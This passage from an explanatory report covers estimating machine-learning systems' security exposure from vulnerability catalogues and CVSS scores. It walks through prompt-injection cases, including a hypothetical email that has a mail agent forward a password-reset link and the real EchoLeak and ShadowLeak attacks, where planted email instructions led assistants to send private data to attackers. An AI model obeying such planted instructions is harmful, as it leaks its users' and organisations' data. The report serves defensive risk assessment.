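# Estimating a machine-learning system's security exposure from a catalogue of known vulnerabilities

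## From a list of known vulnerabilities to an estimate of exposure

A machine-learning system is software that contains a model trained on data. Attackers can break into it like any other software, and they can also attack the model, for example by giving it inputs that cause errors. Security organisations keep public lists of known problems, called vulnerability catalogues. Some list flaws in particular products, while others list general types of flaw or methods of attack.

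A system's exposure is how likely an attacker is to harm it through the catalogued vulnerabilities, and how badly, given who can reach it, how its owner has configured it and what defences it has. A catalogue describes what can go wrong in some system but contains nothing about the particular system being assessed, so estimating exposure from it requires a method. Researchers, standards bodies and companies have proposed quite a few.

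Most of the methods' vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security. A vulnerability is a property of a system that an attacker can use to cause harm. A weakness is a type of flaw, and vulnerabilities are instances of it. If a web form passes a visitor's text straight into a database command, the form is the vulnerability and missing input checks are the weakness. An attack technique is a method of exploiting vulnerabilities, described without reference to any one product.

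Severity is how bad a vulnerability is in general, independent of any particular deployment. Assessors usually base it on exploitability and impact. Exploitability is how easy the vulnerability is to use, given the access, skill and conditions an attack requires. Impact is the harm a successful attack does, either to people and business or to the system's confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and behaviour stay as the owner intended) and availability (the system keeps working). An estimate of exposure also requires the likelihood that somebody tries the attack and succeeds.

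Four types of attack on models come up often. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's behaviour or contents by querying it. In prompt injection, the attacker puts text in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction.

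### One entry in two deployments

Prompt injection illustrates how much severity and exposure can differ. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains several of the main catalogues, lists it as a technique in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry *LLM Prompt Injection* describes crafted prompts that often aim to make the model ignore its original instructions and follow the attacker's. A sub-entry, *Indirect*, covers planted text that reaches the model through a separate channel, such as a website or a database.

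A shop might put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about opening hours and returns. The chatbot has no tools, so it cannot look anything up, run code or send anything. A visitor can type an injection that gets the model to write a rude poem or recite its instructions. But the model reads only what the shop and that visitor have written, so the attacker cannot reach another customer's conversation and mostly ends up with odd text on their own screen. A screenshot could still embarrass the shop, and the harm would be larger if the instructions contained a password.

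An agent is a language model that can act through software tools. If an agent reads its owner's email and can send replies, anyone who knows the address can send it text. A message could tell the agent to find the latest password-reset link in the mailbox and forward it to an outside address. If the agent does this, the attacker gets the link without the owner doing anything. The attacker needs no account and no access beyond the ability to send one email.

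The catalogue entry and any rating of it are the same for both systems, but the attacker's reach and the model's power differ. MITRE's list of weakness types covers this kind of excess power under Execution with Unnecessary Privileges. *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, also from MITRE, gives "Excessive Agency" as another name for it and notes that it can amplify the consequences of other weaknesses. Defences also change the estimate of exposure. If the agent must show every outgoing message to its owner, the attacker has to get past a person as well as a model, although an owner who approves everything out of habit adds little protection.

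### Four kinds of catalogue

The largest catalogue consists of CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) records, each of which is a public entry with a unique number for one vulnerability in a named product or service. The product's vendor or an outside research organisation typically assigns the number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists all the records in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and adds details to some of them, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. A typical entry, listed on NIST's *NVD Dashboard* in June 2026, is CVE-2026-10142. It concerns versions before 2.3.2 of kafka-python, a software library for handling streams of data. A malicious server can exhaust the program's memory or hang its connections by sending a crafted length value. The entry has a publication date and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

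Deepinfo's *Vulnerability Insights*, a security company's running count, listed 416,750 CVE records in late October 2026, including some that had been withdrawn and some without a score. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that new records rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November. There was a large jump around the time of Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to about 106,000 records for the first eleven months of 2026, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025.

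NIST has not kept up with adding details to the records in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). In April NIST (2026) announced that it would add details promptly only to records that meet its priority criteria, and that it would no longer routinely give its own severity score where the submitter had already supplied one. An estimate that relies on the NVD's product lists and scores will therefore have more gaps than you would expect from the number of records. The scores can also be wrong. According to NIST's *National Vulnerability Database* (2026), a calculation error had inflated the numerical scores of about 4,500 records, 19% of those scored under the newest version of the rating system, before NIST found it in April.

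The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE also maintains, lists types of flaw rather than individual flaws. An entry defines a weakness and relates it to broader and narrower ones, and many entries add examples from CVE records and ways to detect and prevent the weakness. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0, dated 28 October 2026, has 956 weaknesses and 1,477 entries in all, including the headings that group them. In April 2026, MITRE added a selection of 17 weaknesses for AI products, but only four of the 17 are specific to AI. One of these, the weakness behind evasion attacks, is a failure to detect or handle inputs modified to fool an automated recogniser. Another, the weakness behind prompt injection, is building prompts in such a way that the model cannot tell user input from the developer's directives. The other two concern unchecked model output and badly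 chosen model settings. None of the four covers poisoned training data or model extraction, so an assessor who started from this selection alone would have no AI-specific entry for either.

The remaining 13 weaknesses are familiar ones such as path traversal, where an attacker manipulates a file name to reach files outside the permitted folder. MITRE observes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities stem from weaknesses that occur in most kinds of software. It also acknowledges that common AI attacks are still hard to distinguish from the weaknesses underlying them, which matters to anyone counting entries.

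ATLAS catalogues attack techniques. MITRE (2023) modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, and drew its contents from observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's aim at a given stage, such as getting access to the model or stealing data. It also includes case studies, such as an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, with losses of over $77 million.

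A technique's entry in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for release 2026.07, has a description, dates, the platforms it applies to (predictive, generative or agentic AI, or the enterprise around it) and any matching ATT&CK entry. It has no severity score. The closest field is maturity, which grades the evidence that the technique works. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "Realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident.

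ATLAS grows quickly and now has a new release every month. The September 2025 release had 15 tactics and 112 methods (66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques). EC-Council, a training organisation, gave the size in August 2026 as 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, because CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* puts the May release at roughly 101 techniques without them. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with banks, technology companies and others that contributed more than 45 of the additions and widened the coverage of agents and language models.

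The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning also covers attacks, including evasion, poisoning and prompt injection, but it classifies the research literature and has no counterpart to the case studies in ATLAS. It separates attacks on predictive models from attacks on generative ones, then sorts them by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An assessor can use it to find the conditions under which a kind of attack works, which ATLAS entries often leave vague.

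The fourth kind of catalogue is the ranked list of risks, and the best known come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer community. In August, OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for applications that use language models. Each entry describes a risk, attack scenarios and countermeasures. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reproduces the ranking, which puts prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. OWASP also has a separate Top 10 for agents. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* explains that the first edition of this list covers systems that take autonomous action. A rank on either list reflects a risk's importance across the whole field, so prompt injection ranks first for both the shop's chatbot and the mail agent.

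The catalogues overlap, so a team that merges them without removing duplicates can count one problem four times. Prompt injection, for example, is a technique in ATLAS, a weakness in CWE, the first risk on OWASP's list and, where someone has found it in a named product, possibly a CVE record. OWASP's cross-references to ATLAS and CWE make duplicates easier to find, but they don't show how much weight to give an entry as broad as "supply chain", which covers a great many separate vulnerabilities.

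### The five steps

Methods for estimating exposure from a catalogue use much the same five steps, though the steps are not always explicit. The assessor selects entries, matches them to the system, judges how feasible each attack is, judges its impact, and combines the judgements.

An attack that nobody has catalogued, or that the assessor leaves out during selection, counts as no risk in the estimate. In ATLAS, the owner of the mail agent can use the platform field to keep the techniques that apply to generative and agentic AI or to the surrounding enterprise, and drop those that concern only predictive models. Using the maturity field to keep only "Realized" techniques shortens the list and normally lowers the estimate, but it ignores attacks that have so far worked only in a laboratory. ATLAS grew by about half between September 2025 and August 2026, so even an unchanged system could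 pick up new matches in that time. An estimate is therefore hard to compare with any other unless the assessor records the catalogue version.

Matching CVE records to a system is nearly mechanical. A team checks, for example, whether it runs a version of kafka-python older than 2.3.2. Attack techniques have no version numbers, so the assessor has to check whether the system meets the technique's conditions. Indirect prompt injection is possible only if text from outsiders reaches the model. The assessor can therefore drop the entry for the shop's chatbot, which never receives such text, but has to keep it for the mail agent, which receives it in every message it opens.

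Feasibility depends first on access. ATLAS has a tactic for access to the model, with levels that range from full knowledge of the model's internals to presence where a system collects its data. CyberDefenders treats access as the central variable in attacks on machine learning, since someone with a copy of the model's parameters can use techniques that someone with only a public interface can't. Some methods express feasibility in words, others in points or as a probability. Several use a success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack worked in a given test. A published success rate is good evidence about that test, but the model, the defences and the number of tries may all be different in the deployment. The rate also doesn't measure how likely anyone is to attack.

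The impact of a vulnerability depends on what the system is used for. When an image classifier mistakes one object for another, the error is a nuisance in a photo album but a danger in a hospital. Published scores cannot account for this difference, so most methods rely on the system's owner to assess impact.

The last step turns many judgements into one result. Some methods work with attack paths, sequences of steps that take an attacker from first access to a goal. Others score each entry by itself and then take the highest score, the sum or the average, and the choice of rule alone can change which of two systems looks more exposed. For methods that score entries separately, a general form is

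E = C( g(f₁, h₁), g(f₂, h₂), …, g(fₙ, hₙ) )

where n is the number of matched entries, fᵢ is the feasibility of entry i and hᵢ its impact. The function g joins feasibility and impact for a single entry, often by multiplying them, and C combines the entries into the estimate E. With attack paths the form is more complicated, because whether a later step is feasible depends on whether the earlier ones have succeeded.

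### The CVSS base score

The most familiar version of g is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of one vulnerability from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit, owns and manages it. Version 3.1 remains in wide use, and many of the methods that estimate exposure borrow its questions or its numbers. An assessor answers eight questions about the vulnerability. Seven of the answers have a numerical weight:

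| Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV): from where can the attacker strike? | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC): does the attack need special conditions? | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR): what rights must the attacker already have? | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI): must another person do something? | None 0.85; required 0.62 |
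| Impact on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), one question each | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

The remaining question concerns scope, that is, whether the harm stays within the part of the system that the vulnerable component's own security controls govern. If it does, scope is unchanged, the weights for privileges are those in the table, and NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the calculation as follows:

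Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, with a ceiling of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, the base score is zero too. Rounding up always goes to the next tenth, so that 4.02 becomes 4.1.

Suppose an assessor looks at a prompt injection that makes a model act against its operator's instructions but leaks nothing and breaks nothing. The attacker works over the network, under no special conditions, without privileges and without help from a user, and the impact on integrity is high. The calculation runs:

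Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0)] = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

Base score = 3.89 + 3.60 = 7.49 before rounding, and so 7.5

This is a high severity on the usual scale, where "high" runs from 7.0 to 8.9 and "critical" begins at 9.0. The exploitability of 3.89 is the largest the formula allows, because every access metric in the vector has the value that makes an attack easiest.

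The formula treats confidentiality, integrity and availability alike, so a single "high" on any of them would have produced the same 7.5. The kafka-python flaw, which can hang a connection, also scores 7.5, so a list sorted by score cannot distinguish a hijacked model from a stalled program. In Deepinfo's count, which mixes versions of CVSS, 7.5 is the most common score, with 42,990 of the 393,103 records that have a score above zero.

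Because the base score adds exploitability to impact, where many risk formulas multiply them, a flaw that is very hard to exploit can still receive a medium score. A flaw that requires physical access, special conditions, high privileges and a user's help, but then gives complete control, has an exploitability of only 0.12 and an impact of 5.87. Its base score is 6.0, a medium severity. That may be a fair measure of how bad the flaw is, but it would be far too high as a measure of exposure for a machine in a locked room.

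The constants 8.22 and 6.42 reflect expert judgement rather than data on attacks or losses. According to *Understanding CVSS v3.1*, an unofficial summary, the working group behind the system assigned real vulnerabilities to severity groups and then, with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche, adjusted the formula until its results matched those groups. The summary also stresses that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to judge risk. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* states that the base score assumes the reasonable worst case across different deployments. The owner of one deployment wants to replace that assumption.

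The environmental metrics in CVSS version 3.1 let an owner adapt a score to a particular installation by changing the base metric values and weighting confidentiality, integrity and availability by their importance there. Version 4.0 keeps this option and adds a threat metric for what is known about actual exploitation. It also rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems, as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains.

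The version 3.1 environmental metrics give the two deployments very different scores. For the shop's chatbot, an assessor might lower the integrity impact to "low" and arrive at 5.3. The mail agent puts confidentiality at risk as well as integrity, and rating both impacts "high" gives 9.1. If the agent reads messages only when its owner asks it to, the attack requires user interaction and the score falls to 8.1. If the assessor decides instead that a stolen password-reset link extends the harm to other systems, the scope has changed and a different formula gives 10.0. Two competent assessors could defend different scores here, and the calculation leaves out the chance that anyone will send the malicious email.

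## What public vulnerability records say about machine-learning flaws

Public severity scores exist only for flaws that have a public record. Ordinary bugs in machine-learning software usually get such a record, but flaws in how models learn and behave are harder to document, as a 2020 note shows.

### A flaw in a training method

In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, published note VU#425163. It concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes such as "stop sign" and "speed limit". Developers usually train them by gradient descent, in which a program adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on the training data. The note covers any neural network trained this way, regardless of who built it or what it is for.

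The attack it describes is evasion. Write f(θ, x) for the label that a network with trained parameters θ gives to an input x. The network is vulnerable if an attacker can find a second input x′ for which

distance(x, x′) < ε, while f(θ, x) = y and f(θ, x′) = y′

Here y′ is a different label that the attacker chooses, and ε is a limit on how far the input may change. An input that is not exactly on the border between two classes has some room around it where the label stays the same, so the note can't be literally right to allow any ε, however small. The note doesn't give the size of this room, which the owner of a particular system would want to know. It gives a range for the attacker's effort, from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time, and says that more access generally makes the attack easier.

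The consequences of fooling a classifier depend on where it is used. CERT/CC's examples include a speech recogniser that transcribes whatever the attacker wants, a face recogniser fooled by printed glasses frames, and a Tesla that changed lanes on a closed course because of stickers on the road.

A vendor cannot fix this flaw in the usual way, by correcting faulty lines of code and shipping a new version, because the training program does what its designers intended. Retraining produces another network that altered inputs can fool. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended ordinary layers of defence around the model and adversarial training, in which developers add altered inputs to the training data. Adversarial training makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. According to the CERT/CC note, cleaning up the inputs or hiding the gradient does not work once the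 attacker knows about it.

The note names no vendors. CERT/CC left every CVSS field blank, and the page displays the empty score as 0, so a tool that copied the score would classify the flaw as harmless.

### Which AI flaws get a CVE number

VU#425163 is CERT/CC's own number for the note, which has no CVE record. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), including three of the note's four authors, studied what would happen if it got one. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, they went through the CVE rules of the time clause by clause. Under those rules, an issue counts as a vulnerability if the product's owner accepts it as one, but gradient descent has no owner. A numbering authority (an organisation entitled to assign CVE numbers) should also accept an issue that violates a product's security policy, and a classifier's tolerated error rate might count as a policy. If there is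 no secure way to use a specification, the rules require one number for all the products that use it. MD5, a cryptographic algorithm with its own CVE record, was a precedent. Read literally, the rules seemed to entitle the note to a CVE number.

Several analysts at CERT/CC argued against giving a CVE number to the flaw in models trained by gradient descent. They saw it as a type of flaw, which belongs in a list of weaknesses such as CWE, and pointed out that not every model trained this way receives input from an attacker. They also worried that many organisations require their staff to fix anything with a CVE number promptly, when nobody had a fix.

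Spring and colleagues then tried to give the flaw a CVSS score. An attacker could plausibly force an error over a network with an automated attack, without privileges or help from a user. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, which is a crash for an algorithm that might steer a car, so they set scope to "changed" and both integrity and availability to "high". This gave a score of 10.0, which they thought was probably unreasonable, and they suspected that CVSS was at fault. It is unclear which worst cases are reasonable when the component could be part of almost anything. A photo album that used the algorithm would get the same 10.0, even though that score was based on a car crash.

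Spring and colleagues also considered assigning CVE numbers to trained models instead of algorithms. Their example was a printed T-shirt that hid its wearer from two published object detectors. A record for a specific model can include specific advice, such as using infrared cameras or enforcing a dress code. But they judged that every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. Every released model would therefore have had an open record, most of them rated critical, and companies would have struggled to identify which of their products contained the model. They made no final recommendation for or against CVE numbers, but concluded that current CVSS practice probably suits neither algorithms nor models.

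The CVE Program's 2024 rules do not let a numbering authority decide whether to assign a CVE ID based only on the type of technology, and they mention AI as an example. In practice, a record still has to be tied to a product. TensorFlow, a library for building models, has CVE records for memory errors. Apple's Face ID has a 2019 record for a flaw that Apple fixed by improving the model, so the flaw may have been in the model itself. Hosted assistants also get records. General susceptibility to evasion or prompt injection is not tied to a product or vendor, so an assessor has to look for it in CWE or ATLAS.

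### EchoLeak and its two scores

In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a flaw known as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's mail and documents. Aim Security, which discovered the flaw, had built a working attack under controlled conditions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the attack. The attacker sent an email containing instructions. Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions, collected data from outside the email and placed it in a request the attacker could observe. This is indirect prompt injection, much like the attack on the mail agent described earlier, but against a widely sold product.

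Microsoft and the NVD both scored the flaw under CVSS version 3.1 and agreed on six of the eight base metrics, according to the full record republished by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). They agreed that the attack works over a network, requires no special conditions, privileges or help from a user, and has a high impact on confidentiality and none on availability. They disagreed about integrity impact, which Microsoft rated "low" and the NVD "none", and about scope, which Microsoft rated "changed" and the NVD "unchanged".

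The NVD's answers give the same impact (3.60) and exploitability (3.89) as the prompt injection scored earlier, and so the same 7.5.

Microsoft's answers require the formula for changed scope. It starts from a combined impact term, S, and then applies different constants:

S = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A) = 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.6568

Impact = 7.52 × (S − 0.029) − 3.25 × (S − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.721 − 0.004 = 4.717

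Base score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29 before rounding, and so 9.3

Changing the two disputed answers one at a time shows how much each contributes:

| | Integrity: none | Integrity: low |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
| Scope changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Scope matters more, adding 1.1 points by itself where integrity adds 0.7. Neither is enough on its own to make the flaw "critical".

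Both sets of answers are defensible. The NVD's answers exactly fit the record's description, which is a single sentence about disclosing information over a network. Microsoft knew how the service worked internally and may have reasoned that a flaw in the assistant exposed mailboxes and files protected by other controls, although Copilot arguably had permission to read them anyway. Neither side explains its answers in the record.

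Readers may never learn of the disagreement, because some databases show only one score. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows only the 9.3 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), while Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows only the 7.5. A company with a special deadline for critical flaws would apply it or not depending on which database it used.

### After the provider's fix

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no exploitation against customers. The record has a tag for products that exist only as a hosted service, and its affected-version field contains a dash, so customers have nothing to install and no version number to check. As far as anyone outside Microsoft can tell, the flaw no longer exposes customers to attack.

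The base score is still 9.3, because it describes the flaw and not its current state. CVSS version 3.1 has optional temporal metrics for that, and Microsoft filled them in. Unproven exploit code multiplies the base score by 0.91 and an official fix by 0.95:

Temporal score = 9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 = 8.04 before rounding up, and so 8.1

Even a complete repair lowers a record's score by only about a twentieth. An estimate based on the scores of every record for a company's products would therefore count EchoLeak as a serious problem indefinitely unless someone removed it by hand.

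The record is more useful to the customer as a warning about this kind of product. Four months later, Microsoft published another Copilot flaw that could disclose information, CVE-2025-59252. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists the same CVSS metric values and score, 9.3. A customer who limits which mail and documents the assistant can read also limits the damage from the next flaw, whether or not that flaw has a public record.

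Suppose another company has built its own assistant, which reads incoming mail and searches internal files. No CVE record names the assistant, so a search by product finds nothing and the estimated exposure is zero. But the company can check whether its assistant meets the conditions that made EchoLeak possible: outsiders' text reaches the model, the model can also read private data, and some of its output can leave the company without a person looking at it. If all three hold, the assistant may well have the same vulnerability.

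ShadowLeak, a close parallel, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive data and send it to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers could have missed it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, with no evidence of real victims.

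Searching by type of flaw is not reliable either. The EchoLeak record lists the weakness as CWE-74, a general category for injection, while INCIBE lists it as CWE-77, command injection. An assessor who searched only for the AI-specific weakness behind prompt injection would miss its best-known example.

### How consistently people score

The dispute over EchoLeak's scope is typical. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score real flaws. Each participant was randomly assigned one of two sets of four flaws, none of which concerned AI. The researchers worked with experts to pick flaws and questions that tend to cause arguments, so the results probably overstate how much scorers disagree about vulnerabilities in general.

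About 60% of the participants rated scope "unchanged" and 40% "changed" for each of the five flaws examined. At that ratio, two participants picked at random would disagree 48% of the time. Finn's coefficient, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when agreement is complete, was between 0.03 and 0.08. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Participants also disagreed about whether an attack needs a user's help. 58% said that a malicious script stored on a web page does, because the victim has to visit the page.

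Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had rated earlier, and 68% changed the severity rating of at least one. In total, 51 of the 118 ratings changed, with 27 going up and 24 going down, which looks more like noise than learning. Half of the repeated items were minor shortcomings that some participants did not regard as vulnerabilities. Without those items, the proportion that changed was about the same, at 25 of 59.

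Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Participants who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. The median assessment took five minutes. Most participants still considered CVSS useful.

Organisations also disagree about how to score the same vulnerability. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared 44,180 records, published up to January 2025, that both the NVD and a numbering authority had scored. For 73% of the authorities, the typical record differed from the NVD's version on at least one CVSS question. Of the 43,997 records in their statistical analysis, 26,931 (61%) had conflicting assessments. Microsoft often reuses descriptions, and its own scoring was not always consistent. When its records were grouped by identical description,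 weakness and product, 75 groups contained different CVSS answers and 84 did not.

Zhang and colleagues asked the NVD, six numbering authorities and other experts to explain the differences. Some attributed them to mistakes or to ambiguity in the CVSS specification. Others said that descriptions were too short, or that a vendor knew things the NVD could not. A difference can also be justified, for instance when one supplier ships the same software with a protective setting switched on. More information does not always resolve a difference. Two analysts who exploited a flaw in runC, a program that runs isolated software containers, found that the attack required high privileges, while the NVD and two of the three suppliers had entered "none".

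Zhang and colleagues report that disagreement with the NVD has fallen. Between February 2025 and March 2026, only 16% of authorities typically differed from the NVD on at least one question, down from 48%. However, this comparison counts every record that the NVD did not score as agreement. That assumption alone lowered the earlier figure from 73% to 48%, so it is hard to say how much of the later fall is real.

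The assumption matters more after the changes of 2026, because there are far more new records and NIST no longer routinely rescores those that arrive with a score. If a flaw like EchoLeak were published today, its record might well carry only Microsoft's score of 9.3, and an assessor would have no visible sign that the score was open to dispute.

### Criticism of the formula

Critics also object to the formula that turns assessors' answers into a score, even when the answers agree. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2018 paper, also led by Spring, which complained that nobody had justified the formula empirically or theoretically. The technical site dotat.at says that adding exploitability to impact is like adding miles to minutes, and questions where the constants came from. *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken* argues that the scores don't correlate with exploitation in the wild. Researchers at Carnegie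 Mellon criticised how the scores are used, arguing that too many organisations treat the base score as the risk a vulnerability poses to them, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*.

The closest thing to a reply from the maintainers is *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a NIST report by Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022). Spring wrote it with staff of NIST and of companies including Cisco and Microsoft. They tested whether the CVSS formula reproduces the maintainers' expert opinion. Its scores differed from the experts' consensus by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 points at most.

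This partly answers the criticism that the constants seem arbitrary, since the formula does what its maintainers intend. The test cannot show that their opinion matches the harm that flaws cause or the chance that attackers will use them. The formula's error is small compared with the differences between scorers, which came to 1.8 points for EchoLeak.

### Evidence of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), published by FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version was a logistic regression on 16 features of a vulnerability and that later versions use a more powerful statistical model. EPSS uses CVSS scores among its inputs, so EPSS and CVSS scores are not fully independent.

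The other source is the list of known exploited vulnerabilities that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps. A flaw's presence on the list is strong evidence that attackers have already used it, but a flaw may be missing only because nobody has noticed or reported an attack.

This kind of evidence can change the order in which a company deals with its flaws. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) sorted vulnerabilities into bands by CVSS and by EPSS and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.00, meaning that the two agreed no more often than they would by chance. Some disagreement is expected, because CVSS measures severity and EPSS estimates the probability of exploitation, but the result means that a CVSS score cannot be used as a measure of likelihood.

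The two Copilot flaws have the same CVSS base score, 9.3, and identical CVSS metric values, but their EPSS probabilities differ widely. GCVE lists EchoLeak at 7.17% on 16 November 2026, higher than about 94% of scored vulnerabilities. STAR Labs lists the later flaw at 0.52%, near the 40th percentile. EchoLeak's probability is about fourteen times as high, which is a large difference even though the two figures are from different dates.

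EchoLeak's figure is hard to take at face value, however. If the probability stayed at 7.17% for twelve successive periods of 30 days, and the periods were independent, the chance of at least one exploitation would be

1 − (1 − 0.0717)¹² = 0.59

That is a 59% chance of exploitation over roughly a year, for a vulnerability Microsoft had already fixed when it published the record. EPSS does not seem to account for a provider fixing the only copy of a service. Its figure also covers exploitation anywhere, so the chance for a particular customer would be lower even if the vulnerability were still open.

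CISA adds its own assessments to many CVE records, using a decision-tree method that Spring and colleagues had proposed as a better fit for machine learning than CVSS. For EchoLeak, CISA recorded no exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and total technical impact. Its assessment of the later flaw, as shown in GCVE, is the same except that CISA judged the attack could not be automated. An assessor comparing only the CVSS answers would have missed this difference. CISA made each assessment within about ten days of publication, so "no exploitation" describes what it knew at the time.

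CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities includes flaws in AI products. In May 2025 CISA added CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. It let outsiders run code on the server without logging in. This kind of flaw is familiar from other web applications, and the list works well enough for it. But with a hosted assistant, much of the evidence of an attack is in the provider's logs, so the public depends on the provider to look for it and report it.

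EPSS and CISA's list are both organised by CVE number, which is the main limit on their coverage of AI. VU#425163 has no CVE number, so it can't have an EPSS probability or appear on CISA's list, however often attackers fool classifiers. The same is true of a company's home-built assistant. Incident databases record some of these cases, but automated tools tend to rely on records with CVE numbers. Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*, reviewed 23 studies on using language models to assess and rank vulnerabilities, and found that most took their correct answers from public records, including CVSS, EPSS and CISA's list. Good results on such a test show that a tool can rank flaws with CVE numbers, which is little help to the owner of an assistant that has none.

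## Fifty-six attacks on language models scored under four general schemes

The owner of an assistant with no CVE record can still score attacks on it using a scheme written for ordinary software. Mansour Bahar and Wazan published an early test of this approach in December 2024. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, they scored 56 published attacks on language models under four schemes: CVSS, DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. They found that most ratings barely varied between attacks, and concluded that the schemes are inadequate for such attacks. Most factors do vary little, but this is weak evidence for their conclusion.

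### How the study produced its scores

The 56 attacks come from research papers and cover seven types, with eight attacks of each type. Two of the types are jailbreaks, in which an attacker bypasses a model's safety restrictions. A white-box jailbreak requires full access to the model's parameters, while a black-box jailbreak requires only the ability to send prompts. The other types are prompt injection, evasion, model extraction, poisoning and membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether particular data was in the training set.

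Mansour Bahar and Wazan thought that rating everything by hand could take experts months or years, so they used three AI systems instead: GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity. Each system rated every factor, and the researchers averaged the three ratings and rounded the result. For questions with named options, they took the majority answer or one in between. They also read the systems' reasoning and challenged it when it seemed mistaken. For example, GPT-4o first gave one jailbreak 8 out of 10 for discoverability because it had used the word to mean how well researchers knew the attack. It changed the rating to 5 after they explained the mistake.

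To check the method, Mansour Bahar and Wazan had the systems rate nine older flaws that already had human scores, none of them in a language model. The CVSS answers matched the human scores completely for seven flaws, but the SSVC answers did so for only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, such as a drop in exploitation, but that would explain only two of the nine SSVC answers that differ. The CVSS result may also be good partly because the records date from 2014 to 2019, so the systems' training data could have included the published scores. That could not have helped with the 56 attacks, which had no published scores.

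### DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC

DREAD is the simplest of the three schemes. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) traces it to Jason Taylor of Microsoft's Internet Explorer team and a 2003 book by Howard and LeBlanc. An assessor rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, each from 1 to 10 in this study, and averages the ratings to get the score. Microsoft later abandoned DREAD because it was subjective, according to EC-Council's *What Is the DREAD Model?*, although other organisations still use it. On a Microsoft page, LeBlanc described discoverability as guesswork and said exploitability can vary a lot between customers.

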